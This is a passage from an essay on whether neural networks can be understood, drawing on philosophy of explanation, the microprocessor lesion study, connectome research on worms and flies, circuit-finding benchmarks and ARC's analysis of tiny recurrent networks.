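small. An isomorphic one has the same structure in a form that the reader knows better. Understanding doesn't carry over automatically between equivalent forms, just as someone who understands a sentence in English may not understand its translation into Finnish. An interpreter takes advantage of this by looking for the form that her reader can follow.

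A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, can in theory match a network as closely as anyone likes. In practice, useful networks tend to produce enormous trees, as Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton found in 2017. Researchers can cut a tree down to a readable size, but this trades accuracy for understanding, because the smaller tree matches the network less well.

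If researchers fit the tree to the network's outputs, the tree's questions need not correspond to anything the network does, even if the tree is small and accurate. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the tree could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. Someone who understood such a tree would understand a different system that happens to give the same answers. Erasmus and colleagues recognise that the old and new explanations must be related in some special way, but having similar outputs is not enough if the aim is to understand the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is interpretation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, with the stricter condition that the simpler account must preserve the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

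### Models as complicated as what they model

People who build computer models call a related difficulty Bonini's paradox, after the business researcher Charles Bonini. As a model becomes more complete and realistic, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the thing it models. Thompson quotes an older version, that the best material model for a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

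The Transmitter's *Not playing around* illustrates the paradox with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as their kingdom. The essay compares this map to Centaur, a language model that researchers adapted to imitate people in simple psychology experiments, such as pressing a button for one colour but not another. Centaur has over 70 billion parameters, about 1,000 times the number of connections in a fruit fly's brain, though this probably overstates the difference because biological circuits have other adjustable properties. Fruit flies also make decisions and learn from rewards, so a model this large may be no easier to understand than an animal that does many of the things the experiments are about.

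A complete low-level description of a network is the extreme case of Bonini's paradox, because it matches the network exactly and is therefore just as complicated.

Psychologists argued about this when networks were far smaller. Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, described a network that learned to pronounce written words. It reproduced many facts about human readers, including which words they find difficult and how they pronounce unfamiliar ones. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, replied that such networks aren't theories of human abilities, or even simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. Kenneth Forster, in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition*, also thought that showing a network can perform a reading task isn't enough without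 a detailed theory of how it does so.

In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green illustrates the same problem with a historian who trains a network to predict political uprisings. Its inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular ideas, and its outputs include revolution, reform and suppression. Between them are 72 units that, the historian says, hold "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". The network predicts well, but Green thinks the historian has learned very little about revolutions from it. He can't conclude anything about them from the number of units, for example, since 70 might have worked as well. In a traditional model of grammar, someone can justify the rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases by showing what goes wrong without it. Green doubts that anyone could justify a particular unit in a network this way.

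Five years before Green's paper, Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, argued that networks can contribute a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. A theory of reading then consists of those principles and facts about reading. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, lists some of the claims that Seidenberg drew from the 1989 network, including that readers don't need a stored entry for each word and that a single process can handle regular words, exceptions and invented words, where traditional theories had two.

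Goldsmith adds that scientists, not models, put forward theories. His best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person might read "cat" as "cot" or as "dog". David Plaut and Tim Shallice built networks that made both kinds of error when damaged. The pattern of errors hardly changed when they varied the architecture, the training procedure and the definition of the task. All the versions had learned attractors, stable patterns of activity that represented word meanings and that similar patterns tended to settle into. Plaut and Shallice could therefore explain the errors without justifying any individual unit.

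Together, Seidenberg's principles and Goldsmith's example answer Green's doubts well, but they largely support McCloskey's point. The network reproduced the errors, but people had to compare many networks before they had a theory of those errors.

Mazviita Chirimuuta made a modern version of the argument in 2021, using models of the motor cortex and the visual system. She argued that in both cases neural networks predict brain activity better than older models but give scientists less understanding of the brain. The statistical habit of calling predictable variation "explained" can hide this difference. Thompson points to a 2019 competition called "Explaining the Human Visual Brain", which judged models by how well they predicted brain recordings.

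Chirimuuta's trade-off may not be permanent. Thompson expects networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better tools and ask clearer questions. One result she cites supports this. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people do the opposite. Anyone who knows this can predict that a classifier will struggle with a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, even though the weights are no easier to read.

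### The extra work

A person who has a true but unusable description of a network has several things to do before she understands it. Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, in which the model completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John", includes an example of each:

- She has to choose a contrast. A full answer to "Why 'Mary'?" would include why the model writes English at all. Wang and colleagues asked only why it preferred "Mary" to "John", so a component that adds 2 to both names' scores drops out of the explanation.
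- She has to drop detail. The researchers' circuit leaves out 118 of the model's 144 attention heads, at a cost of 13% of its performance on the task.
- She has to compress what is left. Few people can keep track of the other 26 heads, but anyone can remember the rule of discarding the repeated name. Whether a large model's behaviour always allows such a short account is a separate question.
- She has to relate the account to other cases. Researchers already knew induction heads from other tasks, so a reader who had met them needed less explanation here. Thompson recommends stating how widely an answer should apply, for example to one network, to every network with the same architecture, or to brains as well.
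- She has to check her inferences. The short rule gives no answer when both names occur twice, so it suggests that such sentences will cause trouble. They did cause some, but the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time, which the rule can't explain.

Mechanists could say that this is just good scientific practice, and that Craver's norm of relevance already requires some of it. They would be right about dropping detail once somebody has chosen a contrast. But the network doesn't determine which contrast matters or how much a reader can remember. Two people with different questions could need different accounts of the same circuit, and both accounts could be correct.

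### A fact about people

One objection is that a true explanation isn't at fault if nobody can follow it. Salmon warned that people may be satisfied with defective explanations and dissatisfied with sound ones, so their reactions are a poor guide to an explanation's quality. Thompson imagines aliens sending Earth an explanation that is true even though no human can understand it. She thinks science should aim first for correct explanations and treat the demand for intelligible theories as an adjustable constraint on that search.

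Philosophers who separate understanding from explanation can accept all of this, since they claim that unintelligible explanations fail to provide understanding, not that they are false. A 57-year deduction doesn't help a hospital that wants its radiologists to notice the mammogram network's mistakes. The objection is also less damaging when people measure understanding by correct answers to what-if questions, because these don't depend on how anyone feels.

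The objection does succeed against a stronger claim people sometimes make, that a network is inexplicable in itself because nobody can currently follow its workings. What people can follow depends on their training and tools, which is why schoolchildren can now solve algebra problems that experts once could not.

### Falsehood and false confidence

A more serious objection is that simplification makes accounts false, and that people may trust them more because they are simple. For example, someone who learns the rule f(x) = x for the network that computes absolute values, but forgets that it holds only for positive numbers, will predict an output of −100 for an input of −100, when the network's output is 100. She cannot tell from the rule itself that she has gone beyond its range.

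Scientists successfully use false assumptions called idealisations. Physicists, for example, often treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. This works because they know roughly when the assumption fails, such as at high pressure. Explanations of networks contain idealisations too. Olah and colleagues left many small weights out of their handmade curve circuit, and Wang and colleagues used averages in place of heads that had some effect. In both cases, the researchers could run the simplified version and measure what they had lost, which is much harder to do with a brain.

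Philosophers disagree about whether such accounts give real understanding. Chirimuuta thinks that the trade-off between prediction and understanding makes more sense if understanding doesn't require strict truth. Michael Strevens holds that understanding something means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that a good idealisation marks what makes no difference. His view fits the small weights in the curve circuit fairly well. It fits the GPT-2 circuit less well, since the missing 13% shows that the discarded heads did make some difference.

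False confidence is harder to measure than lost accuracy. Craver writes that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture responsible for a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output end. Some methods still highlighted much the same outlines, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Someone looking at those pictures might well have felt that they understood the classifier.

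Cameron Buckner has noted that people often don't prefer the most causally accurate account of a decision, so asking users which explanation they like won't solve the problem. It is better to have them make predictions about cases that nobody used to build the explanation. Some of these cases should fall outside the range where the explanation is supposed to hold, to test whether users know when to stop relying on it.

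## What complete wiring diagrams of chips and brains have explained

A good way to check whether a method produces understanding, or only the feeling of it, is to try it on something people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, imagines biologists using their usual methods to try to repair a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts. They buy many identical radios and remove parts one at a time. Eventually somebody finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

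The catalogue is enough to fix a radio with one visibly burnt-out part, but it helps little if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because this does not change how they look or connect. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could still repair the radio, because engineers share a precise, quantitative language for circuits and can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

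In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out this thought experiment on a real chip, the MOS 6502. The 6502 and its close variant, the 6507, ran early machines such as the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it runs the original games. Like a neural network's file of weights, it is a complete low-level description.

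Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They said in advance that they would count as understanding the kind of account that computer engineering students learn. In that account, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the parts it needs, such as the arithmetic unit. That unit might add the contents of two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, and put the result in a register or back in memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Someone who knows this can explain how each module's output depends on its input and rarely needs to mention individual transistors.

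They first used an algorithm designed to find cell types in brain tissue to sort the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections. Some of the resulting groups made sense, such as one containing the transistors that hold a stored value from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflected a mixture of local and chip-wide circuitry, and the grouping didn't reveal how the processor works.

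Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording broke each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. By this test, 1,565 lesions had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors whose failure stops only Donkey Kong belong to adders and other small circuits that any program can use. A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons like that might still be tempted to say that some of them were for Donkey Kong. Whether breaking a transistor stops a game depends on how the game's code uses that circuit before the first frame. Suppose only Pitfall's start-up code, among the three games, adds two numbers large enough to need a carry into the last digit. A fault in that carry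 would stop Pitfall and neither of the other games, but it would also stop a payroll program that added large numbers. Testing a different set of games would probably change the list of "Pitfall transistors".

The remaining methods analyse recordings. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switching on as the equivalent of a nerve impulse, and got results that looked remarkably like those from brains:

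- Tuning curves show how a neuron's activity varies with a property such as brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording display had no direct part in setting it. Their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.
- Most pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the group as a whole switched together far more than independent transistors would. Neuroscientists find the same pattern in neurons and hope to learn from it how they interact. The chip produced it with very simple interactions.
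- Averaging the activity in a region, as some electrodes and brain scanners do, revealed rhythms that differed from region to region. On the chip these are by-products of the computation, and nobody would explain a processor as a set of linked oscillators.
- Granger causality tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that actually work independently.
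- Dimensionality reduction summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Two of them followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these because they had 25 known signals to compare the patterns with. Knowing that a processor has a clock also explains very little about what it computes.

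They conclude that the methods found real structure in the data but fell far short of the textbook account. More data couldn't have helped much, since they already had nearly all the data there could be.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

One objection is that people designed the 6502, whereas nobody designed a brain or the weights of a network. Jonas and Kording agree that this calls for caution but point out that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, no randomness, and far fewer modules than a mammal's brain.

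Design also matters because it guarantees a readable description. Coward (2024) explains in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* that engineers understand computers with trillions of parts by moving between levels of description. The higher levels are more approximate, but engineers can translate between levels fairly exactly because every level involves the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. A system that learned its behaviour needn't have such levels. Coward argues that brains have them anyway, in a different form, because natural selection favours animals that use fewer neurons and can learn new behaviours without losing old ones. This is his own theory of the brain, and we would need separate evidence that training puts the same pressures on an artificial network.

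A chip also differs from a trained network in where its program is stored. The 6502 runs whatever instructions are in memory, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game cartridge, so a person could know every wire in the processor and still know nothing about the game. A search of the processor for transistors specific to the game was bound to fail because none existed. In a trained network, any procedure for a task is in the weights, so someone who searches the weights is at least looking in the right place.

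The choice of behaviour is a more serious weakness. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the circuits for the joystick were missing. A lesion counted as harmful only if the chip failed to draw a first frame, and starting a game uses many of the processor's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They reply that neuroscientists are in the same position, since no animal behaviour uses only one of the brain's functions. This reply is fair for brains but hardly applies to artificial networks. Wang and colleagues could isolate one small task from everything else GPT-2 small does by giving it thousands of sentences that differed only in the names.

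Mechanists would add that Jonas and Kording looked for important parts without first breaking the task down into operations. Anyone who suspects that a game needs addition can work out what an adder must do, feed pairs of numbers to the chip, and look for wires that carry the sum. Jonas and Kording agree that this would have helped. They think neuroscientists could understand a processor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

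Brown (2014) had reached a similar conclusion in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In the story, one researcher puts an electrode cap on a computer's motherboard, and another studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. The second researcher correctly finds that damage to the video card disrupts the display, but this doesn't explain how a video card works. Brown recommends more mechanistic theory and experiments that could prove a specific mechanism wrong.

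The chip study counts against the belief that a complete parts list, a lesion for every part and enough recordings will explain a system without a hypothesis about what the parts are doing. Few mechanists believe this, so the study is poor evidence against their view, though people who collect very large datasets sometimes write as if they believed it. Marr's followers can claim more support, since the missing hypotheses were about what the chip computes. But Jonas and Kording didn't show that such hypotheses would have been enough, because they already knew the right answer and judged the results themselves. A stronger experiment would have given the simulator to people who had never heard of registers or adders, and compared those who started from a theory of the task with those who started from the data.

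It is also much easier to think of the right hypothesis about a processor than about a brain, because people invented processors. Jonas and Kording warn that if the brain isn't simple, guessing models and ruling them out might never lead to the right one.

### Maps of the worm and the fly

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, traced from electron microscope images. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used these reconstructions to find which neurons receive signals from the worm's touch receptors. They then killed candidate neurons with a laser and watched which worms no longer moved away from a touch. Their work is a large part of why Craver and colleagues can say that neuroscientists understand how the worm backs up. The map and the lesions led to an explanation because the researchers were studying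 a simple, well-defined behaviour and had a hypothesis about the route from touch to movement.

The map has been a weaker guide to the rest of the worm's nervous system. It shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, and the responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release molecules called neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing neuron isn't wired to. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring did.

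A connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system, isn't a complete low-level description the way a file of weights is. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what each transistor in the 6502 chip does with its inputs, but nobody knows this for every neuron in a worm. If a simulation based on a connectome fails, the cause may be these missing facts rather than a flaw in the idea that a complete description would explain the animal.

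The adult fruit fly's brain is a harder case, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. An international consortium published the full map in 2024. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation with very little added biology. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and a neuron's probable neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It did similarly well on the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

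This is more than many people expected from the wiring alone, but both behaviours are close to reflexes, with a short route from sensory neurons to motor neurons. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and its neurons are silent until stimulated. It is therefore poorly suited to predicting what a fly will do without a stimulus, or how hunger will change the fly's response to sugar.

Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled the gaps in another way. They built a model network using the connections among 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, and trained it to detect motion, as engineers would train an artificial network. Training set the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, which the researchers had left open. The activity of the model neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Predicting this activity required both the wiring and the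 task, which is good evidence that a mechanism needs a computational account. The result also gives some support to explaining a network by its objective, although the researchers needed a detailed map as well. They also had to know, or guess correctly, that these pathways are for detecting motion, and for many parts of the fly's brain nobody can yet say what the task is.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used simulated networks in 2025 to study how far wiring determines activity. They gave two networks the same connections but different properties for the individual neurons, and trained one to imitate the other. In networks whose neurons feed back on one another, the wiring often did little to determine the activity. Recordings from a small share of the neurons removed much of the uncertainty. A researcher with a connectome may therefore need far fewer recordings than one without, but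 she still needs some.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers have all of these facts for artificial networks, so they can run an experiment that neuroscientists can't. They can build a mechanism into a network, then score interpretability methods by how much of the mechanism each one recovers.

The simplest way to build a network with a known mechanism is to write the mechanism as a program and translate it into weights. Tracr, a tool built by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains why compiled networks are an unrealistic test. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, so a method might do well on them and fail on a trained network.

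Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, InterpBench, consists of 86 small transformers that they trained to follow known programs or circuits. During training, they run the program on one input and replace the value of one of its steps with the value from another input. They make the matching replacement in the network and penalise it if its output doesn't change in the same way. A network can pass this test while other components also affect the answer, so they also replace the values of components that are supposed to be idle, and penalise the network if the output changes. The trained weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do.

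ACDC, which prunes connections by patching them and checking the effect, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing in tests against known circuits. The two methods had looked about equally good in earlier tests, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand.

Methods for finding circuits are often scored by the chance that a randomly chosen connection inside the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a model to contain a known circuit for the "Mary and John" task. The best method they tested scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. Patching each connection to measure its exact effect scored only 0.28, although the better methods only estimate that effect. On GPT-2 small, by contrast, exact patching was the best method for finding circuits that reproduce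 the model's behaviour.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. But they also note that it tests connections one at a time, and the effect of removing several together may be different. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, express this as an interaction between two connections:

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

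Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the model's score when a researcher patches each connection alone, and δ₁₂ is the change when she patches both. Suppose either connection can carry a signal by itself. Patching one changes nothing, so δ₁ = δ₂ = 0, but patching both lowers the score by 3. The interaction is −3, and a researcher who tested only single connections would have dismissed both. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter could have been redundant in this way, which single lesions could not have shown.

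Tan and colleagues also show that the usual score can make a method look better than it is. In their 16 test cases, the true circuit typically makes up about 6% of a network's connections. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, a method with an excellent score of 0.95 ranks the average circuit connection above 95% of the other 247. That still leaves about 12 wrong connections ranked above it, almost as many as there are right ones.

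When Tan and colleagues allowed each method to return a circuit no larger than the true one, typically 71% of the connections ACDC returned were correct, and it found 56% of the true connections. For the 15-connection circuit, this would mean returning about 12 connections, 8 of them correct, and missing 7 true ones. EAP-IG, which estimates effects from gradients, scored 58% on both measures, even though it had the highest typical ranking score. Tan and colleagues' own method trains a second network on known circuits to recognise circuits in new models. It ranked connections nearly as well as EAP-IG but did worse than both EAP-IG and ACDC at identifying circuits within this size limit.

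Their results also bear on faithfulness, the standard test when nobody knows the true circuit. One version of Subnetwork Probing found circuits that reproduced the networks' behaviour much more closely than those from Tan and colleagues' method, but it was only about as good at identifying the true connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, combining several methods improved the circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. But the competition scored circuits by faithfulness, so it is unclear how much closer the winners came to the true mechanisms.

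Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on small, simple networks won't succeed on large ones. This is plausible for ACDC but less certain for gradient-based methods. They found that their training procedure made the gradients unusually small, which may handicap those methods in a way that ordinary networks wouldn't. Tan and colleagues also found that 48 of the benchmark's 86 models have the same circuits as 8 others, so it provides fewer than 86 independent tests. Success on the benchmark may not carry over to ordinary networks either. For the "Mary and John" task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different methods and scores pick out different sets of attention heads, and that no single combination of method and score recovers the whole known circuit.

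Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would show only which connections are causally relevant, not what each one does. Gupta and colleagues say that InterpBench isn't suitable for testing descriptions of what a component does. A researcher with a perfect score would have an accurate version of Jonas and Kording's list of essential transistors, but would still have to find out which ones perform addition.

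## How far small, fully known networks have been understood

A network with ten weights should be much easier to explain than a chip or a fly's brain, and it should be easier to tell when the explanation is finished. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026 to test this. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and in the networks below all of them are weights.) The largest network ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied at length has 432, and ARC says it has failed to fully understand it.

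Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has over 100 million parameters, but they only wanted to know which attention heads perform one task and how. ARC wants an explanation that would let someone work out how often the network is right.

### A network with two units

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. Between steps they keep a hidden state, the activations of a few units. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two units and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

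ARC also built a version of this network by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Call the units a and b, and start both at zero. When a number x arrives, their new values are

new a = ReLU(−a + b + x)
new b = ReLU(a − b − x).

After the network processes both numbers, the score for the first position is a − b and the score for the second is b − a. The network outputs the position with the higher score.

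If the inputs are 3 and 1, the 3 changes the state from (0, 0) to (3, 0). When the 1 arrives, the sum for a is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the sum for b is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The state is now (0, 2) and the scores are (−2, 2), so the network correctly picks the second position.

Anyone can check other pairs in the same way, but nobody can check all of them. There is a short reason why the network always works. After the first number, x₀, unit a holds x₀ if it is positive, and unit b holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. Either way, a − b = x₀, so the network remembers negative numbers even though ReLU never outputs one. After the second number, x₁, the state is

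a = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
b = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The units hold the positive parts of the two differences. If the first number is larger, only b is above zero, and the second position gets the higher score. If the second number is larger, only a is above zero, and the first position gets the higher score. The network therefore gives the correct answer for every pair of unequal numbers.

The ten weights determine all of this, but a person who has only the list of weights must still work out what the units do together. She can learn that from the reason, which mechanists can count as a mechanistic explanation. The reason also helps her answer what-if questions. If one output weight changes from 1 to 0.9, the network still never makes a mistake, because only one unit is above zero and the scores still have opposite signs. But if the weight from a to itself changes from −1 to −0.9, the units no longer hold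 exact differences. With inputs of 3 and 2.9, a becomes 0.2 and b becomes 0.1, so the network wrongly picks the first position.

### Estimating accuracy without samples

Trained networks are messier than this one, and nobody can tell by inspection whether an explanation of a larger network is complete. ARC therefore proposes a numerical standard. In its view, explaining why a network performs well means giving a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from the network's structure instead of measured on sampled inputs. The estimate should improve as the explanation does. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a very crude mechanistic estimate is 10%, the accuracy of a random guess.

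An example from number theory shows how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose someone wants to know whether more of the numbers up to about a billion have an even or an odd number of prime factors. She checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. Sampling would lead her to expect a similar proportion among the rest. A mechanistic estimate might instead assume that the two outcomes are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 results would then not change the estimate for the other numbers, and the expected lead for even would be only 40 in a billion. The researcher at ARC who gives this example admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The rough rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

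ARC judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p and a researcher tests it on N random inputs, the expected squared error of her result is

p(1 − p)/N.

For the 432-parameter network, p is 0.953. With 1,000 inputs, the typical error is the square root of 0.953 × 0.047/1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. Each input takes roughly 2,600 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimate has to reach about the same error with 2.6 million multiplications.

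Someone could beat this by luck, since a guess of 95% is only 0.3 points off. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. A fixed guess would do badly on this test.

ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

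### Counting surprise

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is meant to show when an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits, where correctly calling one toss of a fair coin is worth one bit and an event with probability p is worth log₂(1/p). The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The explanation itself is surprising to the extent that it relies on apparent coincidences. The remaining surprise is how unexpected the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation.

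ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, takes one bit and reduces the total to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so the last OR always combines a value with its negation and must output TRUE. Checking this pattern across all the gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

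ARC says that someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Training selects a network from the many that the same architecture allows, and a narrower selection takes more bits. Picking the best of 1,000 random networks, for example, takes about ten bits.

The definition also allows for networks that have no short explanation, such as image classifiers if Lillicrap and Kording are right. If a network has memorised its facts, and nobody can find an explanation with less total surprise than a lookup table, the table is a good enough explanation by ARC's standard.

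### The ten-parameter network after training

The trained version of the two-unit network makes about one mistake in 13,000. To explain this, ARC looked at the difference between its scores, which has the form

c₀x₀ − c₁x₁

for positive numbers c₀ and c₁. In the hand-built network, both are always 2. In the trained one, they take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions they are unequal, but in a direction that does no harm there. In the other two, where the network has to tell nearly equal numbers apart, they match to within about one part in 2,048. The network might therefore get 3 and 2.999 wrong, but not 3 and 2.9. The geometry of the regions gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to do as well as this handful of calculations.

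ARC then counts the surprise:

- Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, costs 14 bits.
- Checking which of c₀ and c₁ is larger in four of the regions costs 4 bits.
- Finding that they match to one part in 2,048 costs 11 bits in each of the other two regions, or 22 bits in all, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left over. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training applied, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But nobody has measured that amount. Its upper limit is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which would be 320 for ten 32-bit weights. The claim of full understanding is reasonable, but it depends partly on ARC's judgement.

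### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the regions one at a time works for two units and two numbers. In a recurrent network, each extra number adds another pass through the units, and the regions can multiply exponentially. Checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

The 32-parameter network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let ARC handle similar cases together, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that use different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smaller one, but it learned enough to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

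The 432-parameter network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is correct 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in this network instead, and worked out roughly what five of the units do. The table shows four of these units as the network processes 2, 5 and 3, using ARC's rounded weights.

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
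| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the newest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far (2, then 5, then 5 again), or zero if every number so far is negative. Unit 7 holds the amount by which the newest number falls short of that maximum. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest. After the last step, unit 7 is at 2 because 3 is two less than 5, while unit 6 is at 0 because 3 would be the largest if the 5 were not there. The 5 must therefore be the largest number and the 3 the second-largest. Unit 1 works like unit 6 but ignores the number two places before the newest.

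ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that works out what the maximum would be without each of the ten numbers in turn. It is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 units, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be using the same arrangement throughout. In Craver's terms, the hand-built network shows how a network could possibly do the task. Most of the trained network's 11 remaining units have dense connections to the others, and ARC hasn't matched them to anything in the hand-built one. It also hasn't accounted for the errors from rounding the weights, which matter more for the more complex units. It therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and it would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major research breakthrough.

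One reader who took up the post's challenge found that a simple formula in the two largest numbers so far closely fitted the inputs to four of the units, but could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern. Another, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit badly hurt the network's accuracy. Keane also found that the network made no mistakes when all the inputs except the two largest were zero, which suggests that its usual mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Once a large number has arrived, the units switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence. For a known sequence, the remaining steps are linear, so Keane could combine them into a single matrix. But which matrix applies depends partly on the order of the two largest numbers and the gap between them. Keane described an early version of this account as lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving".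 To meet ARC's standard, someone would have to deduce these patterns from the weights and use them to calculate the accuracy.

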